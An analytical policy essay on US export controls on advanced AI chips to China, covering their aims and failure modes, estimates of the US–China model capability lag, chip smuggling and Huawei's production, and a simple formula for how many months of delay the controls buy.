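# What governments can do if AI export controls fail to stop rivals from building advanced AI

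## What AI export controls try to deny, and what would count as failure

An export control legally requires a licence before listed goods, software or services can go to certain countries or users. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machinery for making them, away from China and a few other states. Japan and the Netherlands have adopted partly matching rules for chipmaking equipment. This is a denial strategy, which withholds what a rival needs to build a capability. Here the capability is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Chips suit this strategy because officials can count them and sometimes stop them at a border, which is much harder with researchers or published ideas.

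Whether the strategy is failing depends on what it is for, and officials have given more than one answer.

### Why the controls aim at chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, as it processes a vast body of text and other data. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power, or compute, at C ≈ 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Developers have increased N and D together, so C has grown very fast. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and chips in a large cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that US regulators later chose as a legal threshold, would take one chip about 8,000 years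 and 25,000 chips about four months.

Training GPT-4 also took roughly 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI chips), according to Barath Harithas in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Harithas cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could take millions of GPUs by 2030.

The chips used for training also have to exchange results after every step, so slow links between them leave fast processors idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside each processor, has to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Running a finished model (inference) for one user takes far fewer chips than training it, and memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. But the number of chips needed grows with use, so a country that wants millions of people and software agents using a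 frontier model all day needs a great many, even if it never trains another model.

Few firms can supply any of this. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits and are needed for the finest patterns. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, only the United States and a small number of democratic allies produce advanced chips and many of the key inputs. Without this concentration, export controls could not deny rivals these products.

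American law extends that position. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. *United States Announces Export Controls* points out that every high-end chip has some connection to the United States. The rule therefore covers even chips that never enter the country.

Chipmaking machines are much easier to control than chips or design software. The machines are heavy, sold in small numbers, and need experts to install and maintain them. Chips are made by the million and fit in a suitcase, and software can be sent across a border undetected. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, draws this contrast, which explains much of what has gone wrong with the controls since.

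### How the controls developed

Before 2018, American firms sold China much of what it needed to build a chip industry. Their sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The first Trump administration targeted particular companies. It put the telecommunications firm Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive listed US goods, and in 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that anyone made for Huawei.

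The Biden administration moved from restricting individual companies to restricting whole technologies. In September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level, and the bureau said it would refuse most applications. The rule also added controls on chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

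Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with the limits. The A800 had the same processing power as the banned A100, but its links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In October 2023 the bureau rewrote its thresholds around total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and its successor, the H800, under the controls. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which has much less processing power but fast memory, which made it well suited to inference. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself and added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to the Entity List.

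By then chips were also reaching China through third countries, and in January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed states could expect to be refused. Most other countries were each capped at about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, and a government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Smaller orders, up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year, needed no licence. Big cloud companies could win trusted status and exceed the caps if they met security standards and kept most of their AI computing in the United States. The rule also extended controls for the first time to the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.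 The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the design a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments.

The second Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, that it would not enforce it. Its policy towards China alternated between tightening and loosening controls. In April it required a licence for the H20. In August it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. It then opened a path for the stronger H200, but with conditions so strict that it had approved no exports by late February 2026, according to Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. In November 2026 a new rule tightened controls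 again by restricting remote access, the renting of controlled chips over a network. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Four aims and the verdicts they produce

The official aim in 2022 was to stop military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making and mass surveillance. It also controlled civilian sales because, in its view, China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it too hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant and a critic of the controls, objects that there is no evidence of any military using an advanced generative model for a new and decisive capability. That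 is a fair point about the record, but controls imposed only after such evidence appeared would be too late to deny a rival that capability.

Sullivan's speech set the broader aim of leading at the frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, observed that this aim nearly erased the distinction between civilian and military uses of advanced chips, and CSIS's *Seismic Shift* interpreted the 2022 measures as an attempt to slow Chinese development dramatically or even freeze it. The aim rests on a belief that the first country to build superhuman AI will gain a decisive advantage, perhaps because recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, might turn a small lead into a large one. But Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, as saying that export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance.

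A third aim is to limit how widely a rival can deploy AI across its economy, intelligence services and armed forces. Officials have seldom stated this aim separately, but Morrison Foerster describes the controls as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies need to "develop and deploy" frontier models. The licence requirement for the H20 also makes much more sense as a limit on deployment than on training.

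Governments can also use export controls as leverage. In May 2025 the bureau told makers of chip design software that they needed licences for sales to China, and in July it withdrew the demand after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The controls had helped win a concession, but former officials quoted by the Congressional Research Service disliked this kind of trade, since earlier administrations had refused to negotiate over national security controls.

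Harithas's estimates for the end of 2025 show that the verdict on export controls depends on their aim. They give the United States 14.3 million AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The American chips are also faster, so the gap in computing power is wider than this ratio of about three to one. Anyone who wants to limit deployment can call this a success. Harithas thinks it matters more whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the largest American training runs. The paper judged that China could already match clusters of about 100,000 GPUs and might keep pace towards 500,000. By that standard, the controls were failing at the frontier, at least until single runs require millions of chips. Neither measure settles much about the military aim, which depends more on who gets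 to use the chips, since simulating warheads or training a targeting system probably takes a small share of China's 4.6 million.

Opinions of the H20 sales also depend on what the controls are meant to achieve. The sales did modest damage to the aim of keeping a lead in training and much more to the aim of limiting deployment, but they helped those who wanted to use the controls as a bargaining chip. A government that hasn't ranked these aims can always claim its controls are working by choosing the aim that fits the results.

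### Four kinds of failure

Controls can fail through leakage, when a rival obtains or uses foreign chips and tools that the controls were meant to deny it. Much of this is diversion, in which controlled chips reach forbidden users through smuggling, front companies or third countries. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report that Singapore has charged three men over the purchase of $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips, which then went to Malaysia. Forbidden users can also use chips remotely without obtaining them. Governments can respond to diversion and remote access with inspections, tighter rules for sellers and cloud companies, and prosecution, although the Carnegie Endowment warns that smugglers tend to move to another country when Washington closes off a route.

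Some leakage is legal because the rules were too loose to prevent it. About 2.7 million of the 4.6 million chips in Harithas's estimate for China, some of them projected, are Nvidia models built to fit under American thresholds. Only a different threshold or licensing decision, not stricter enforcement, could have stopped those sales.

Controls can also fail through substitution, when the rival makes its own chips. In 2022 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC reached the 7-nanometre class, which many experts had thought beyond it, by exposing each layer several times with older deep ultraviolet machines. ChangXin Memory went from almost nothing to about 5 per cent of the world memory market in five years. Border checks can't stop chips made inside the rival's country, so the response has to target chipmaking machines, their components and the engineers who service them. *Export Control Loopholes* (McGuire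 2025), a former official's testimony to Congress, called controls on such equipment and on advanced chips among the most powerful tools available. Triolo replies that the controls themselves drove China to substitute faster. If so, more controls could make this kind of failure worse.

Leakage and substitution are easy to confuse. Harithas counts 1.9 million Huawei Ascend chips as Chinese domestic production, but Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million of the dies that go into Ascend processors. The newer 910C uses two dies, so they would be enough for up to a million processors. Some of what looks like Chinese production may therefore be Taiwanese output obtained by fraud. The right response to that fraud is to check foundries' customers more closely, but this would not limit what SMIC makes.

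A rival may also need less compute over time, because better methods get the same performance from fewer chips. The standard example is DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose R1 model roughly matched leading American models in January 2025. Shivakumar and colleagues treat it as a sign that ingenuity can substitute for scale, but the example is less clear than that because DeepSeek trained on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 threshold. Licensing rules cannot stop a rival from using a better algorithm, particularly a published one. But published methods also help the leader, which has more chips to use them on. Efficiency gains therefore do more damage to a policy of permanently denying a rival some fixed capability, such as help with designing a weapon, than to a policy of staying ahead, which may still work.

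Finally, a rival can steal a model or copy some of its abilities. A model's weights are a computer file, so a rival that steals them gets the result of a huge training run without owning the chips that performed it. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, cheaply copies part of the stronger model's ability and requires only access to its answers. Chip controls still limit how many copies the rival can run. Beyond that, the defence depends on AI companies protecting their models from spies and watching for customers who collect answers in bulk. The AI Diffusion Rule would have barred companies from storing the most powerful closed models in arms-embargoed countries, but a legal ban on exporting weights does not prevent theft.

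### Rivals, and everyone else

The rival in nearly all of this literature is China. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP called China "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists Russia, Iran and North Korea as facing the same refusals, but none is a serious contender to train a frontier model, and plans to deny them chips attract little debate.

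Open-weight models can put advanced AI in the hands of groups that could not train it themselves. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model, and running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Several of China's best developers, including DeepSeek, publish their weights. If one of them catches up and publishes its model, North Korea, a criminal gang or a terrorist cell can have the same model that day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could lower the barriers to chemical and biological weapons for states and non-state groups alike, but its control on model weights covered only closed models. A chip embargo on China can at most delay publication for a group that needs only one working copy.

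## Measuring whether the controls are failing

Analysts can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. They can also estimate how many chips get past the controls, how many China makes and how much its developers copy. The lag between models is easier to measure but harder to interpret, since smuggling, Huawei's chips and clever engineering could each produce the same small lag. Estimates of the causes show a government what to fix, but smugglers and chipmakers work to hide the numbers needed to make them.

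### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time a rival country's models take to match the performance of a leading country's models. The basic way to measure it is to take a Chinese model's score on a set of benchmarks (standard tests), find the first American model that scored as well, and count the days between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for open-weight models with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had scored higher by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until the follower's next release, release-day figures make the follower look closer than it usually is. Still, Kimi's release-day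 lag of 64 days was about half the 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a more careful method, borrowed from school exam statistics. CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty match, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. On CAISI's scale, the odds that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

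The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Public tests can understate the lag because developers can tune a model to them and the questions can leak into its training data. Some have also become so easy that good and very good models get similar scores. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

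The lag also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but one from February 2026 in hacking. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the hacking lag of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different hacking tests and found a slightly longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

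Two broader averages fall in the middle. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on how long a task each model can complete.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
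| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on release day, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all skills | about 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all skills | about 8 months |
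| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 months |

Estimates of the lag range from three months to nine mostly because they use different models, dates and, above all, tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding, which Axios reported under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Raschka's method puts K3 95 days behind when its weights came out. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guessed six months, because he thought the model probably does better on benchmarks than in practical work. British and American government testers found it well below the frontier in hacking. Doubling the lag measured by a public index is a crude correction, but the results for K3 and the 17-benchmark comparison both support it. This correction would put Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months behind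 on release day and six months behind in early December.

All of these figures compare released models. American laboratories hold back some of their strongest models for months, and Chinese laboratories may do the same. If the Americans hold theirs back for longer, the real lag is longer by the difference. This matters most to anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model for its own research. Indexes of open-weight models can also miss part of the Chinese frontier. Alibaba has kept the weights of its largest Qwen models private, so those models don't appear in Raschka's count or Epoch AI's average. Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because the pace of progress changes. Zvi argued in discussing K3 that the lag had shrunk in months, but that each month had come to contain more progress.

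### Chips that get through

Customs records offer one way to estimate leakage. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. That is enough power to run roughly a million H100s, or 700,000 of the newer Blackwell chips.

Their public evidence comes from comparing two countries' records of the same trade. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's AI servers, records where it ships them, while China records where they were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

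This mismatch proves only that servers reach China through other countries. That is legal for ordinary servers, which the customs category also includes, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. The servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much. The researchers count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

The evidence that many of these are AI servers is strong, but the total is harder to check. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy about 27,500 servers. With eight chips and a draw of about 14 kilowatts per server, that comes to 220,000 chips and 0.4 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the headline figure. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-export from the United States is the largest route. Customs records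 don't show which chip is inside a server, who the final user is or whether the seller had a licence, and they leave out every chip that a Chinese company rents abroad. Some of the recorded trade could also be lawful, now that Washington licenses certain sales of the H200.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses court cases and press investigations to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch AI used two methods. It added up known allegations of diversion, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales.

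The weak point in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is its assumption that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is discovered. The two extremes give totals that differ eightfold. Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is an indictment over $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the other concerns missing chips at the Singapore company Megaspeed. Earlier estimates from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its black-market estimate on the CNAS method.

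Analysts also disagree about whether smuggling is growing. SemiAnalysis finds that the price per server jumped in 2026, a sign that more of the servers carry AI chips. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites a researcher on a Bloomberg broadcast who thought that smuggling peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025 and then fell, or became better hidden. The researcher also noted that black-market prices for controlled chips in China have risen. Higher prices suggest that the controls are making chips scarcer, but soaring demand would also raise prices.

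### Megaspeed and the gap between detection and enforcement

Megaspeed rents out computing power and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024 whether the company helped Chinese customers get controlled chips. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site in June, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (AiSeek, 2026). Press investigators later found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and under Epoch AI's model it is possible that none did.

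Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security, and delayed an Entity List designation for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for action. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on 23 November 2026, after leaks made the case public. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

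These were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. The number of new listings mostly measures a government's willingness to act, so an analyst who used it to track smuggling would have concluded that there had been little that year. The US government had known about this suspect for about two years before it acted.

Inspections can also miss smuggling if they happen before the chips are moved. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, which relays a report by The Information, dealers waited until Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested servers in Southeast Asian data centres. The dealers then took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false descriptions and rebuilt them in China.

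### Chips that China makes

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC manufactures most of its new ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million. That puts Huawei at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

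Much of that output still depends on foreign memory. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or has obtained through smugglers. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. Only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and calculates that Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relied only on domestic high-bandwidth memory.

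SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of chips that work, so outsiders have to infer them. One clue is that Huawei shrank the two processor dies in its flagship from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. The chance that a die has no defects falls exponentially with its area. At an illustrative rate of one defect per 400 square millimetres, about 19 per cent of the larger dies would have no defects, compared with 37 per cent of the smaller ones. Huawei probably made the dies smaller because SMIC's process makes large ones too expensive.

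SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about SMIC. It forecast that manufacturing capacity would stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025, because SMIC would be able to make at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month and Huawei needs at most 20,000. This forecast is more compatible with Epoch AI's estimate than it first appears, because processors are no use without memory. McGuire also concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia.

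The main dispute is over what to count. Epoch AI finds that the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 may equal Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar, the measure that matters most for inference. Other Chinese chip designers, including Alibaba and Cambricon, add to China's total. But Ascend chips probably achieve less of their theoretical performance than Nvidia's do, because their software is immature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. The clearest sign that Chinese chips can replace foreign ones would be a near-frontier model that a Chinese company had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Alibaba plans to train its next model that way.

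### Copying from American models

Distillation leaves no customs record, and most of the public evidence of it comes from the companies that say their models were copied. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting millions of answers from Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse and favour tighter controls, but only they have the account logs.

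Distillation could not explain all of Chinese progress. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each make 20 billion tokens, while developers begin by training a frontier model on tens of trillions. Copied answers help most in the later stage of training, when a developer teaches a model already trained on a great deal of text to reason and carry out tasks. A few billion good tokens can make a large difference at that stage. Zvi thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled", and that Moonshot is closer to the frontier in this later stage than in the first.

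If distillation is important, Chinese models should be strongest at whatever their developers collected answers about and weaker elsewhere. K3 fits that pattern. It is excellent at front-end coding but poor at writing exploits, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. But a company that put more effort into coding would get the same result. A better test will come as American companies close fraudulent accounts and hide more of their models' reasoning. If the lag then widens while the supply of chips holds steady, distillation had been shortening it considerably. The evidence so far suggests that distillation does shorten the lag, but nobody has shown by how many months.

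### Signs that the controls are working

In November 2026 the evidence that the controls were working became much stronger. Days after Washington restricted remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and admitted that the company's next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba's AI cloud business had grown 53 per cent in the latest quarter. Its chief executive now expects growth of 30 to 45 per cent, and may scale back a plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres until Alibaba's own chips arrive (Sean, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud*). Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed its next release.

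Executives have some reason to blame Washington for disappointing results. But telling investors to expect slower growth hurts a listed company, so these statements are better evidence than complaints to journalists would be. Tencent's announcement is evidence that the rule on renting chips abroad is having an effect now and that the controls leaked before, because the rule could hurt Tencent this quickly only if the company had been relying on chips abroad.

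Sellers have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues report that banks have paused loans for related data centres.

### The missing counterfactual

The effect of the controls is the difference between China's lag today and the lag it would have had without them. Only today's lag is observable, and benchmark results showing a lag of four to six months are consistent with three different cases. If Chinese companies would have caught up by now with unlimited Nvidia chips, the controls caused the whole lag. If the companies would have been four to six months behind anyway, the controls have achieved nothing at the frontier. And if scarcity pushed them to become more efficient, as some critics believe, the controls may even have helped them.

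Analysts have only poor comparison groups for measuring the controls' effect. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet on 3 December its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to chips therefore doesn't guarantee a model near the frontier, and some of the Chinese lag probably has causes other than the controls. But Amazon and Moonshot also differ in talent, strategy and much else, and one pair of companies isn't enough to estimate the effect.

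Comparing the years before and after October 2022 doesn't work well because the controls didn't take effect all at once. Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips stayed legal to sell to China until October 2023, and the stockpile of foreign memory lasted into 2026. Some of the controls' effects are only starting now.

The remote access rule of November 2026 is a better test, because it came suddenly and companies immediately described its effects. Training a model takes months, so most of the consequences should appear in releases during 2027. Analysts will learn more by recording an expected lag now than by explaining the lag afterwards. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, has already warned that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. But American companies are cracking down on distillation at the same time, so a wider lag in 2027 would have at least two possible causes.

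### What the indicators show in December 2026

The controls are succeeding in limiting China's deployment of AI. The United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10, according to the researcher in the Bloomberg broadcast. Rhodium Group also estimates that the United States has six or seven times as much as China. Huawei cannot close that gap soon. Smuggling weakens the controls most. The same researcher attributes about a third of China's domestic AI compute to it, though with great uncertainty, and without that third the gap would be more than ten to one. Alibaba's lower growth forecast is direct evidence that the shortage limits how much AI Chinese companies can sell.

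Whether the controls have failed at the frontier depends on how large a lead Washington wanted. They have not kept China a couple of generations behind. The best Chinese models are probably four to six months behind the best released American ones. Britain's hacking tests suggest that the lag shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly, so the trend is uncertain. The controls have failed if the goal was the large and lasting lead that Sullivan described in 2022, but if six months could be decisive, it is too early to call them a failure, particularly before the effects of the November rule are visible.

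None of these measurements tracks the Chinese military's use of AI, but they show that the controls cannot reliably prevent it. If the military wanted 10,000 good chips, it could get them from the several hundred thousand that have been smuggled. It can also download Kimi K3.1 Pro. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes that probably obtained restricted Nvidia chips directly. If the aim is to deny the military any access, the controls have failed, though they may still limit how widely it can use AI.

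The controls give Washington more leverage than they did a year ago, because Chinese companies have just told their investors how much they need American chips. But those companies are also working to reduce that need. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026), and Alibaba expects its cloud business to return to its earlier pace of growth in 2028. If Alibaba is right, Washington has about two years to trade away the controls on favorable terms.

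## Estimating how much time the controls buy

Export controls that fail to stop a rival can still slow it down. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, but they make it harder and more expensive to get at first. A government planning for the controls to fail needs to know how many months they will delay a rival.

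### A formula for the delay

Suppose the leading country has k times as much compute as its rival. What a developer can build depends on effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If better algorithms and data halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute doubles without a single new chip. Let the rival's effective compute grow G-fold a year. After t years it has grown Gᵗ-fold, and the rival reaches the leader's present level when Gᵗ = k. The delay in years is therefore

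t = ln k / ln G

Rhodium Group estimates k at six or seven. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts it at nine or more, so 6 and 12 are reasonable test values. For hardware, a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Publications* has compute capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year, rounded here to 2.5. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, G is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. A gap of 6 then gives a delay of about 11 months, and a gap of 12 gives about 15. Doubling the gap adds about four months whatever its starting size, so even a big success in enforcement adds a modest amount of time.

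If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead, G is 25 and the delays shrink to about 7 and 9 months. Each doubling of the gap adds less than three months of delay, which weakens the case for accepting serious diplomatic damage to widen it. With a gap of 6, a ten-month defensive project just fits within the delay if efficiency grows at the slower rate, but at the faster rate it has to start before the danger appears.

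The formula gives the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level, but the leader will have advanced by then. If both keep growing at the same rate, the rival stays the same number of months behind.

Controls can also lower G. If they held the growth of Chinese hardware to 1.5-fold a year while efficiency grew 3-fold, a sixfold gap would take 14 months to cross instead of 11. If American hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the gap itself would also widen from sixfold to tenfold within a year.

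### The part of the delay that the controls cause

China would probably have trailed in compute even without export controls. If the gap would then have been k₀, the controls add ln(k/k₀) / ln G years to the delay.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that the controls made their compute about 60 per cent more expensive. If the controls did not change how much Chinese companies spent, they widened the compute gap by a factor of 1.6. At G = 7.5, that is worth slightly less than three months. This estimate is probably too low for today, because companies that cannot find chips at any price also spend less on them.

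Calculations from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggest that strict controls could buy more time. The institute estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have at least 21 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 would cut that to at most 6.7 times. At G = 7.5, the difference amounts to about seven months of lead, and more if Chinese demand were high. Smuggling shortens the lead by about as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites the institute's estimate that smuggling on the usual scale would reduce a 31-fold advantage to 10-fold. These ratios count only one year's new chips, so the balance of installed compute would shift more slowly.

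### How fast methods improve

Efficiency is the least certain number in the formula. The standard older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given result in pre-training, the first stage of training, falls 3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2- to 6-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho guesses 10-fold for training as a whole, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50, and admits that his guess might easily change.

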